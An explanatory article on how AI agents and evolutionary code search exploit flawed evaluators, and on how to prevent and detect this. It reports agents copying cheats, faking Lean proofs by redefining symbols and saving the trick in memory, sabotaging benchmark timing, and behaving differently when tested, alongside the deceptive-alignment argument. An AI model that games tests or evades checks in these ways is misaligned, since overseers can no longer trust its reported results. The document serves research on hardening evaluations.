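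Imitation was weaker when only notes passed from one task to the next. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most evolutionary systems start a new conversation for each candidate, so a proposer is more likely to pick up an exploit from the code it sees than from a habit formed earlier in the run.

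Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and no program had an "accepted" label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so an example of cheating does not always spread.

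Warnings from honest agents in the team chat helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the example cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

The experiments made cheating unusually attractive because no honest program could pass every test. An evolutionary search normally leaves room for honest improvement, so its proposers might copy exploits less often. But its outer loop would keep selecting the exploit as a parent, which did not happen in Vaid's teams.

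Agents at Google DeepMind shared something closer to an archive. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they were proving mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library. One agent worked around a bug in the grader, which cut off an expression with nested parentheses, and then noticed that the grader blocked only four Lean commands. An agent could still redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true without any change to its text.

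This exploit was deliberate, at least by the time the agent recorded it in its memory as a breakthrough to save for later runs. Other agents looked in the library for good techniques and found the false proofs. By 12:43, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

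## Whether such a loop behaves like an adversary

An agent that saves an exploit for later runs, as one did at Google DeepMind, seems more like an opponent than a search procedure. When a search procedure exploits a flaw in the evaluator, an engineer can fix the flaw and restart the search, but an opponent might expect the fix and prepare for it.

### The argument from security

Much of the case for treating AI systems as adversaries comes from computer security. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a security expert describes a program that reads a kilobyte of input at a time. Of about 10^2400 possible inputs, 10^100 make the program misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program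 may be able to find one deliberately.

A planner can also try to manipulate the measurement itself. The essay *AI safety mindset* uses the example of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that always takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Hutter imagined people training the agent by controlling its reward signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking over the signal. AIXI compares plans by predicting their results, so it could rank this plan above obedience without trying it first.

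*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) extends the worry to systems that nobody designed as planners. Training selects a network for its behaviour, and the selected network may be a planner with its own goal. The paper's example is a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It has five attempts, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B straight away, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, training leaves its goal unchanged and it can then go to B three times, so a robot that knows all this will go to A until training ends.

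*Useful Does Not Mean Secure* illustrates the fear with an imaginary, poorly built bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them until it can collapse all at once, and then brings down every other bridge in the world.

These works describe a planner with its own goals as having four abilities that a plain search seems to lack: inferring a flaw before testing it, accepting a loss now for a gain later, preparing for a repair, and hiding what it is doing. They don't claim that every AI system is like this. According to *AI safety mindset*, "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary".

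The security expert in MIRI's dialogue also explains why security is hard: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Strong selection for unusual states of a program will find some that the program's designers never imagined, and an outer loop applies this selection whenever unusual states score well. *AI safety mindset* compares ordinary engineering, which needs one design that works, with security, which needs a design that withstands every attack an opponent can think of. An evaluator has to meet the security standard because one overlooked flaw can let the outer loop select an exploit.

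### Finding a flaw

Without any planning, selection can find exploits that look like sabotage. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes GenProg, which repairs programs by genetic programming. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, it produced a program that returned an empty list, the same exploit as in the earlier sorting example. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and its peers.

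A language model also lets the search infer flaws in its tests. The coding agent that built a lookup table instead of a C compiler had evidently inferred that the visible tests would not change.

Knowledge can also lead to an exploit without any understanding of the flaw. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment with NetHack, a 1987 computer game set in a dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) built a reward model from a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in the game, then used it to train agents by reinforcement learning. One task was to reach the Oracle, a character somewhere between levels 4 and 9. Earlier methods had often failed, but the new agent succeeded 40% of the time.

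The agent did so without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. In NetHack, this causes hallucinations that make every monster keep changing its appearance. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the evaluator counted this as success.

Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that the language model's judgments of progress made the agent explore more deeply and so discover rarer parts of the game. The case differs from evolutionary search because the language model shaped the rewards and did not propose actions. But if their guess is right, a language model's general knowledge of a task can help an agent find an exploit even when the model has no information about the flaw.

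Access to the evaluator's internals may help selection in a similar way. Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber used an evolutionary algorithm to tune a small controller for the game Doom. The controller practised inside a neural network's simulation of the game and found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs. The trick does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that the controller could read the simulator's hidden internal state, which made the simulator easier to manipulate. The evolutionary algorithm could exploit this without a plan because it only had to compare scores.

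### Accepting a cost now

The robot on the grid gives up two chances to reach B in exchange for three later ones. The equivalent in evolutionary search would be to submit a candidate that scores worse now so that a later one can score better. A proposer can avoid accepting a lower score by writing several pieces in one edit, even if each piece would be useless alone. A plan that takes several edits is harder to carry out because the outer loop tends to drop low-scoring candidates. A MAP-Elites grid may keep one as a stepping stone, but only because its cell is free, and the next call to the model usually has no record of the plan behind it.

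Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions that a planner must meet before it has a reason to behave well temporarily:

- It has a goal that extends beyond the next time training changes it. Otherwise it has nothing to protect.
- It knows that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea what the objective is. Otherwise it sees no reason to hold back.
- It expects the threat of being changed to end. Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting.

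The outer loop usually doesn't change the proposer's weights, so the closest equivalent of being changed is having a candidate rejected. If rejection counts, a proposer can meet the last two conditions fairly easily. The prompt often makes clear that a score determines which programs survive, and a capable model can guess that the search will end and someone will use the winner. Hubinger and colleagues thought a system would have difficulty discovering by exploration that the threat of being changed can end, and would have to work this out by abstract reasoning or start with some expectation of it. A language model could get that expectation from ordinary text about software development.

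The standard loop doesn't give the model a lasting goal. Each call starts a new conversation, so any goal that extends beyond that conversation would have to come from the model's original training. Agents that keep notes or share a database come closer to having a lasting goal, because one call can leave instructions for the next. A system that retrains its proposer during the search comes closer still, because the proposer's output then affects its own weights.

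### Hiding from a test

Selection has produced hiding in programs that could not plan, although hiding seems to require a plan more than any of the other abilities. Wilke and colleagues (2001) studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, organisms that copied themselves more slowly but tolerated mutations well beat faster ones at high mutation rates.

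The organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Charles Ofria tried to prevent this in order to study tolerance of mutations separately. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

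Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate and passed the test. In the main environment, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had. This result doesn't require the "understanding of the test" that Dharna and colleagues describe. The test removed fast mutants unless they happened to stop copying at those inputs, so it selected for organisms that behaved differently when tested.

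Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. In a simplified model, an organism that performs a task with probability *p* passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and later benefits from the task with probability *p*. The chance of doing both is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. Selection can approach that value by trial and error. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting in real time any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

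The organisms adapted to the first repair only after Ofria had made it. Physicists working with William Punch saw something similar in an evolutionary search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which their energy model did not rule out. The physicists fixed the model, and the search then found an arrangement that violated a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration. The search was only responding to the current scores, though repeated exploitation can look like a contest with a determined opponent.

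In an ordinary evolutionary search, selection does not favour exploits that are harder to detect, because nothing removes high-scoring candidates. If someone adds a check that removes suspected exploits while the score still rewards them, selection favours exploits that pass the check. A person who reviews the archive, deletes the obvious exploits and continues the search could have the same effect, because the exploits that remain are the ones the reviewer missed.

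### Exploits, knowledge and intent

Discussions of adversarial AI often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that a program exploits a flaw. The second is that the proposer represents the flaw, meaning that it has information about the flaw and uses that information to decide what to write. The third is that the system wants the exploit beyond the current run.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the outer loop can supply |
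|---|---|---|
| The program exploits a flaw | It scores well but fails a held-out evaluation, or clearly skips part of the intended task | The whole exploit, by selecting among unplanned changes |
| The proposer represents the flaw | It describes the flaw before any candidate has exploited it, or its proposals change when someone changes the flaw in the code it reads | Clues, such as scores and earlier exploits in the prompt |
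| The system wants the exploit beyond this run | It gives up some of its present score to keep the exploit available later, in varied situations and without instructions to do so | A place to store plans, such as notes or an archive, but not the goal itself |

A high score in one run can't establish that a system has a lasting goal. Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether something is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer was optimizing for that. Different goals can also produce identical behaviour for a long time. If every door in a set of mazes is red and nothing else is, an agent that looks for doors will behave just like one that looks for red things. The two would behave differently in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red.

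The equivalent test for a proposer is a situation in which it can't both get the highest score now and keep the exploit for later. The DeepMind agent was not in that situation, because it could save its exploit without lowering its score. An agent that records whatever works would have made the same note.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without exploiting the test. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus a question about it. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or to test whether the model was paying attention. Despite its suspicion, it did the task. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, evaded a test without any concept of one. An agent that actively tried to learn how an evaluation scored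 it would resemble an adversary more than either.

### How much intent matters

Wahi's September 2026 paper implies that intent matters less than which exploits a method can produce and favour, and how many resources it has to search for them. "There is no requirement that the optimizer explicitly understand the evaluator's defect," Wahi writes. Keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to make an exploit more common. The empty list, the deleted answer files and Ofria's organisms all support this view. It also lets engineers look for flaws in an evaluator without first determining a model's intent.

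Understanding still changes how long a search takes. In the earlier example of a program that stores the answers to three tests, a proposer that recognized the flaw needed far fewer calls than selection did. Wahi's framework allows for this because it separates what a method could produce from what it is likely to find. But anyone who applies the framework has to consider the proposer's knowledge as well as the number of calls, since a model that can read the scoring code may succeed with a budget that looks too small for blind search.

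Intent matters more when people keep testing and repairing the evaluator. An evaluator that catches 99% of a large sample of exploits will probably keep catching about 99% if later exploits come from the same source in the same way. But an opponent who learns which exploits get through will use only those, so the 99% figure soon becomes useless. The opponent could also hold back a second exploit until someone repairs the first flaw. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar concern about using one optimizer to check another, since the checker might need to be better at finding problems than the other is at hiding them.

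Selection can make the old figure useless too. Once the outer loop finds an exploit that gets through, it uses that program as a parent many times, and most later exploits will get through as well. But selection can't prepare for a repair that hasn't yet affected any score. Wahi likewise distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from a cycle in which people revise the evaluator and the search adapts again. In a single run with a fixed evaluator, a lasting goal probably adds little danger beyond its effect on what the proposer tries. Over a series of repairs, it could add a great deal, especially if agents keep notes between runs.

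### An experiment to separate planning from selection

An experiment could measure the two contributions by independently varying whether the proposer can read the evaluator's source code and whether the search uses an archive with a selecting outer loop or independent sampling. All four combinations would have the same number of runs and use the same model, tasks and number of tokens, and a held-out evaluation would help to identify exploits. The proposer should write each candidate without running any code, because testing its own drafts would introduce selection into the runs meant to lack it.

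The researchers would plant several kinds of flaw in the evaluators. If planning and selection combine as in the earlier calculations, runs should find the full exploit about this often:

| Planted flaw | Neither | Archive only | Source code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test cases never change, and each stored answer raises the score | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |
| One odd output makes the evaluator skip every check, and only the source code reveals it | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often |
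| The evaluator checks only the start of each output, and the source code reveals this but not the exact cutoff | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Often |

The hidden cutoff is the case that best tests hybrid search. The proposer can learn from the source code what kind of exploit to write, and the archive lets later candidates get closer to the cutoff. If runs with both did no better than runs with only the source code, the archive would be contributing little.

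Access to the source code could also have effects unrelated to the flaw, since it makes the prompt longer and draws attention to the scoring. To check for this, some runs should give the proposer similar code without the flaw, while the real evaluator still has it. If exploits are common only when the proposer is given the true code, it must be using information about the flaw, which would be good evidence that it represents the flaw.

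An archive likewise lets the outer loop favour high-scoring parents and shows the proposer earlier programs and scores, which are clues to how the evaluator works. Additional runs could choose the earlier programs at random and still show their scores. The proposer would then get much of the same information without the outer loop favouring successful candidates.

The planted flaws should be fairly easy to find, because if exploits are rare, the experiment needs many more runs. If exploits occur in 2.5% of runs under one combination and 5% under another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 900 runs of each combination. If the rates were 20% and 50%, about 40 runs of each would be enough.

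The same setup could test whether a proposer anticipates repairs. The researchers would fix the flaw halfway through each run, warning the proposer in advance in some runs but not in others. They would then compare the candidates it wrote before the repair in the two sets of runs. A search that responds only to scores should produce the same kinds of exploit in both. If the warned proposer began to write exploits that would survive the repair, even though they scored no better at the time, it would be planning ahead. Its goal might still be only a high final score in that run. To test whether its goal extends beyond the run, the researchers would have to let it give up some of that score to benefit a later run.

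## Preventing and detecting exploits

An exploit is possible only if the evaluator has a flaw. To find the exploit, a search also needs an archive that collects partial exploits, a proposer that can plan one, or a lot of luck. Engineers can therefore remove the flaw, keep exploits out of the archive, or limit what the proposer can edit and see. They can also run a detector to catch whatever gets through. All of these defences can fail if the search keeps running with them in place, and most reject some legitimate programs.

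### Evaluators that cannot overstate a score

AlphaEvolve's polygon with clustered corners passed because the evaluator treated nearly equal distances as equal. *Exact arithmetic* needs no such tolerance. It stores one third as the fraction 1/3 instead of 0.3333, and √2 as the positive solution of *x*² = 2, so two numbers count as equal only if they are exactly equal. Exact arithmetic is slower because the fractions and formulas grow longer with every step of a calculation.

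*Interval arithmetic* is usually faster. It stores each number as a pair of bounds, such as 1.41421 and 1.41422 for √2, and rounds outward at each step so that the true value always lies between the bounds. Suppose the radii of two circles in the packing puzzle add up to 0.2. If the distance between their centres is between 0.2001 and 0.2002, the circles don't overlap. If the bounds are 0.1999 and 0.2001, the circles might overlap, so the evaluator has to reject the packing.

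Interval arithmetic can prove that one number is larger than another, but it generally can't prove that two numbers are equal. It could therefore have rejected AlphaEvolve's polygon, but it couldn't have confirmed a correct one. This limitation hardly matters in circle packing. The circles in the best packings touch, but shrinking each of the 26 radii by a billionth opens gaps wide enough to verify and lowers their sum by only 26 billionths.

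For the moving sofa problem, Georgiev and colleagues used a conservative evaluator, which counted only the area it could prove stayed inside the corridor. One way to get such a proof is to leave a margin. If no point of the sofa can move more than a thousandth of the corridor's width between checks, then any point farther than that from the walls at one check can't reach a wall before the next. The evaluator counts only the points that pass every check, and together they form a sofa that can get around the corner.

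A path that jumps through a wall now lowers the score, because a larger jump requires a larger margin. The margin also removes a thin strip of legitimate area along the sofa's edge. Running ten times as many checks makes the strip about a tenth as wide but takes ten times as long.

A known limit on the score allows a check that takes much less work. The 26 circles have to fit in a square of area 1, so their areas add up to at most 1, and their radii therefore add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Any reported score above this must be wrong, however the program produced it. The check would still miss an exploit that reports a lower score, such as 2.7.

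None of these methods adds a constraint that nobody wrote down. An evaluator with perfect arithmetic would still accept the empty list as sorted.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover all inputs, not just the particular ones a test covers. In Lean, a small checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Faulty arguments fail however persuasive they are, and generating millions of them doesn't help unless the checker has a bug.

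The guarantee applies only to the statement that somebody wrote down. For the sorting task, an engineer might require a proof of this theorem:

```
theorem in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort_list xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

In words, whatever list of whole numbers goes in, nothing in the output is out of order. The program that returns an empty list satisfies this, and its proof is trivial. A second theorem rules it out by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input:

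```
theorem same_items (xs : List Nat) :
    (sort_list xs).Perm xs
```

Even then, a program could store the sorted versions of the three lists that the evaluator times and sort all other lists slowly. It would satisfy both theorems because its output would always be correct. The theorems don't cover speed, so they wouldn't rule out a program whose measured speed is misleading.

The agents at Google DeepMind got false proofs accepted by redefining the symbols in a theorem. To prevent this, engineers can keep the theorem and its definitions in a file that the agent can't change, and have Lean list the axioms that each proof relies on. Requiring proofs also means that the search has to discard any correct program that the proposer can't prove correct, and each later edit may need a new proof.

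### Penalties, partial credit and fixed tests

Most evaluators measure programs rather than prove things about them, and Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users is mainly about evaluators of this kind. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that when a score adds up several measures, AlphaEvolve may raise one and ignore the others. It recommends lowering that measure's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. When a score subtracts a penalty for breaking a constraint, the search may favor programs that break it and gain more than the penalty subtracts. Google Cloud then recommends a much larger penalty and, if that doesn't work, an explicit instruction that such solutions are invalid whatever they score.

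Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends penalties rather than outright rejection, even for hard constraints. A program that passes four of five tests is probably closer to a solution than one that passes none, but the search can't use that difference if both are rejected.

The two recommendations can conflict. Suppose the score is a program's speed-up multiplied by the share of tests it passes. A broken program that is ten times as fast and passes four of five tests scores 8, so it beats a correct program that is three times as fast. An evaluator can give partial credit without this problem by ranking every invalid program below every valid one. For example, programs that fail a test could score between −1 and 0, depending on how many tests they pass, and only programs that pass every test would get credit for speed. This works only if the tests detect invalid programs.

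A subtracted penalty also has to be larger than anything an exploit can gain. Google Cloud suggests scores of −10,000 or −100,000. In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' circle-packing runs, a candidate's reported sum of radii was above 10 billion, so subtracting 100,000 would have made no practical difference. Replacing the score with the negative number is safer than subtracting from it.

Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which prevent a program from winning by a lucky draw. But if the seeds also fix the test cases, a program can memorize them. An evaluator can reduce both problems by scoring all current candidates on the same cases and replacing the cases from time to time. Google Cloud's safeguard is to test the winners on held-out data.

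Some of the suggested checks take very little effort. Running a program twice on the same input exposes any reliance on randomness, though this would not have caught Cloudcast's false prices. A program that finishes in microseconds is probably returning a stored answer, according to Google Cloud, but it may instead be calculating the answer with a formula.

### Keeping exploits out of the archive

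In Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second agent reads each candidate program after it is scored. If the agent concludes that the program exploits the evaluator, the outer loop can't choose it as a parent. This is a stronger measure than the self-critique in the KernelBench study, which only added warnings to later prompts and had mixed results.

The table compares circle-packing runs with and without this review, under the same limit of 40 million tokens. In some runs, the proposer could also search a record of past trials.

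| Proposer | Candidates, no review | Candidates, review | Best valid score, no review | Best valid score, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 452 | 338 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex with record | 742 | 568 | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 110 | 101 | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini with record | 90 | 87 | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the review improved results with the stronger model, but their figures show a tie in one setting and a lower score with the review in the other. The smaller model did worse with the review in both settings, and the reviewer never flagged any of its programs. Reviews use up tokens, which left the stronger model with about a quarter fewer candidates. With only two runs per setting, the differences in score could also be luck.

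The review prevented absurd winners. Without it, the researchers had to discard every score above 3 before comparing results. GPT-5.2-Codex still found packings scoring up to 2.63599 with exploits in the archive. It may have found those packings before the exploits spread, or on islands the exploits had not reached. Checking scores against the limit of 2.88 would have caught the absurd ones with almost no computation, so a reviewing agent is more useful on problems where nobody knows the highest possible score.

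Excluding flagged programs also favours exploits that the reviewer misses, just as Ofria's test favoured organisms that could pass it. In one Vesper setting, the reviewer flagged an average of 92 candidates per run. If a reviewer has a 1% chance of missing each exploit, independently of the others, at least one will get through in about 60% of runs with 92 exploits.

A proposer that reads why a program failed, as in GEPA, may learn from the reviewer's comments how to disguise the next exploit. Saving a second, independent reviewer for the final winner avoids this, because the search can't adapt to that reviewer. But if the winner is an exploit, much of the run may have been wasted.

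### Selecting on a private score

A proposer can't easily tailor a program to tests whose results it never sees. AIDE², the system described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, gives its agents one score to work with and uses another to decide which agents to keep.

The candidates in AIDE² are research agents, programs that direct a language model to improve other code. Their tasks include training models, solving contest-style programming problems, and improving the prompts and code around other AI systems. An agent receives a public score for each solution it tries. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The agent's grade is the average of its private scores.

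Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, reads the code and grades of earlier agents and rewrites the best one so far. The new version replaces the old one only if its grade is higher. Every version has the same dollar budget for each task, so none can win by spending more.

Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. In this run and two others, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score. The system might have accepted those if it had selected on the public score.

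The researchers then looked for exploits in speeding up GPU kernels, a kind of task not used in selection. Each agent saw only how fast its kernel ran alone. A kernel counted as an exploit if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast alone but crashed or kept less than half of the speed-up inside a real training program.

| Agent | Exploits in 38 cases |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% |
| After the fifth accepted rewrite | 39% |
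| After the seventh accepted rewrite | 32% |
| Engineers' agent | 39% |

The share fell from 55% to 32%, or from 21 cases to 12. If the cases were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, but some cases may involve the same kernel. The rate would also fall if the agent failed more often to speed up kernels, because a kernel that is no faster alone can't count as an exploit. A general loss of ability is unlikely, since the final agent did better than the original on all four other benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not include kernels.

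Private selection is only one possible cause of the fall. The final agent's code differs from the original's in several ways that could each reduce exploits:

- Every prompt for new code includes a reminder that a hidden test will score the solution and that the model should prefer robust approaches.
- The agent divides its attempts among five strategies, including one called "robust_simple", instead of always editing the top scorer.
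- Its prompts contain a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, so the model sees fewer past exploits that it could copy.

The reminder alone might account for much of the change. Another new rule was meant to avoid picking a solution that scored high by luck. On the benchmarks where the researchers replayed this rule, it never changed which solution the agent submitted, so it can't account for any of the change there.

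All the exploit rates come from a single line of descent, and there was no comparison run that used public scores for selection. To identify the cause, researchers would have to repeat the whole search several times with each kind of selection, and also remove the new features from the final agent one at a time. Each run takes eight days, so the repeats would take a lot of computing time.

The final agent also repaired a flaw in one task's private scoring script, which crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The researchers find it interesting that the system fixed the script instead of exploiting it, but a crash would normally lower the grade, so selection would have tended to favour the repair. The repair also shows that an agent's code could affect how a private test ran, and a different edit might have used that access to gain an undeserved score.

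A private score becomes less reliable the more it is used. The agents that worked on the tasks could not see their grades, but the agent that rewrote those agents saw every grade and could have learned what scored well on the private tests. Selecting for high grades also favors lucky agents. Among 100 equally good agents whose grades vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest grade will be about 0.025 above the average. The four other benchmarks had no influence on selection, so they are better evidence of progress than the rise in the grade.

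Some flaws affect both private and public tests. If neither checks that a program schedules every transaction, a program that schedules only three will do well on both.

### Limits on what the proposer can edit and see

A planned exploit often depends on changing something outside the intended task. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it made small edits. The paper bases this on case studies and gives no rates. One example is the program that deleted a chip's memory limit. Confining edits to a marked block could have prevented the model from changing that limit.

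Restricting only the size of a change gives little protection, since a one-line edit can delete a memory limit. A restriction on where changes can be made protects the evaluator only if the system enforces it, and OpenEvolve did not do so in Poudel and colleagues' runs. Google Cloud recommends comparing the code outside the markers with the original after every edit. It also suggests rejecting programs that use functions such as `exec` and `getattr`, which can give a program access to things outside its own code.

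Small edits can also keep the search from reaching a program with a different structure if the versions in between score badly. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. Before allowing full rewrites, the user should move out of the file any code that doesn't need to evolve. The paper compares a cap on the number of changed lines to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which keeps a model close to an earlier version. In evolutionary search, the cap applies to each edit separately, so hundreds of small edits can still add up to a completely different program.

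An evaluator can also let the proposer edit everything and then restore the important parts itself. Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025), in *Progress over Points*, did this in a contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. The proposer could change any line, but at run time the evaluator put back its own training data, test data and formula for measuring error. It also held constant which other words the small model could use when predicting a word. The search still cut the best training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds.

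Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out any real improvement to the error formula. They accept this limitation because a program could otherwise switch to a formula that gives a low error for poor predictions. A later version might accept a new formula if the evaluator could verify that it always gives the same result as the old one.

Google Cloud's other recommendation is to hide the scoring code from the model. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit by an agent that could read this code. On one KernelBench task, the score was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the candidate. The agent's program found the reference in memory and slowed it down by making it do useless calculations, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Agents with access to the scoring code used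 this trick twice, while agents without access never found it in 49 attempts.

Hiding the code doesn't hide every flaw. Zhong and colleagues also told three models to cheat on 1,968 computer tasks using only the task descriptions, and found exploits in 323 of them, or 16%. An outer loop can also find a hidden flaw by selection, without information about how the evaluator works. Hiding the code also deprives the proposer of useful information, such as the kind of number that AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication evaluator would round to.

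### Comparing detectors

Researchers can look for exploits by having a language model read a program or by running the program on held-out tests. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared these methods on 154 difficult programming problems. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let coding agents read and edit the rest. Several language models judged the final programs, and a third detection method checked for changes to the test files. People then reviewed the 27 suspicious cases.

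On problems with a clear specification, the two best judges made no errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The judges did worse on nine problems whose tests contradicted the instructions or rejected valid answers. The perfect results rest on very few cases, because the comparison included only 12 real exploits and, according to the paper's percentages, only about four of these were on clear problems. People did not check most of the programs that no detector flagged, so an exploit that every detector missed would not appear in the figures.

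Held-out tests added little to this. Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of them were exploits, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other shortcut solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the tests covered too little. Monitoring the test files found one edit, by an agent whose program was correct anyway, and five deletions by an agent that had already passed and was apparently tidying up.

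The hidden tests in this comparison may have revealed so little because they came from the same set as the visible ones. In *SpecBench*, the hidden tests combined features that the visible tests checked separately, and they exposed much larger failures. Gabor and colleagues also point out that misleading text in a program can sway a model judge but doesn't affect the result of a held-out test.

These agents made individual attempts, with no outer loop to keep the programs that a detector missed. A live competition comes closer to that situation, since people and agents can keep submitting. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, describe a defence for contests in writing fast GPU kernels, where anyone can read the scoring code. KernelGuard combines three kinds of check:

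- Fixed rules, initially written by experts, look for known tricks such as tampering with the timer.
- A physical limit rejects impossible speeds. For example, if a kernel has to read 8 gigabytes on a chip that can read 8,000 gigabytes per second, it can't finish in less than a millisecond.
- A language model with access to tools investigates submissions. When it is confident that it has found a new trick, the system adds a cheap rule to catch it.

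With the third step, the defence takes fewer resources over time and is easier to audit. The share of submissions that exploited the scoring fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998 after the organizers introduced KernelGuard. Changes in the contestants or tasks between the two periods could explain part of the fall. Both figures also omit exploits that nobody recognized, and contestants had more reason to disguise their exploits in the second period.

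### Repairing an evaluator by attacking it

Zhong and colleagues automated the search for flaws as well as the repairs. Their *hacker–fixer loop* uses three agents and repeats these steps:

1. The hacker tries to pass the evaluator without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and the loop stops if they all fail.
2. The fixer reads the successful exploit and changes the evaluator to block it.
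3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If its solution no longer passes, the loop undoes the repair and tells the fixer what went wrong.

A weak hacker finds more flaws when it can read the scoring code, even though the agents that the evaluator has to withstand can't, and when tasks with similar evaluators share repairs. One KernelBench task ended up with defences from 13 other tasks and none of its own. These defences include running the candidate and reference programs separately, so that one can't slow down the other, and drawing test inputs from unpredictable seeds.

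The loop's hacker and fixer both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. To test the repaired evaluators, the researchers used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, sometimes with hints from public reports of exploits. They tested on one KernelBench task, since all its tasks share the same scoring code, and on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, in which agents work at the command line.

| Share that passed the evaluator | Before repairs | After repairs |
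|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks with hints | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks with hints | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

Reaching the 98% for repaired KernelBench evaluators took an extra step. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. It didn't use the standard method for loading custom GPU code, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method along with the exploits. In the eleventh round, the fixer tried the standard method, found that it no longer worked and narrowed the defence responsible. But the broader version was copied back from other tasks in the next two rounds, and the finished evaluator rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The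 researchers then had the fixer relax two defences, which restored the pass rate without making any of the attacks work again. When they relaxed the same defences in the version from the fifth round, the success rate of attacks without hints rose from 0% to 61%, which showed that much of that version's apparent security had come from rejecting almost everything.

The zeros for KernelBench also cover only a fixed set of attacks. The researchers collected the attacking programs once and replayed them against each version of the evaluator, so the attacker had no chance to adapt to the repairs. An evolutionary search could adjust to them with each new candidate. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

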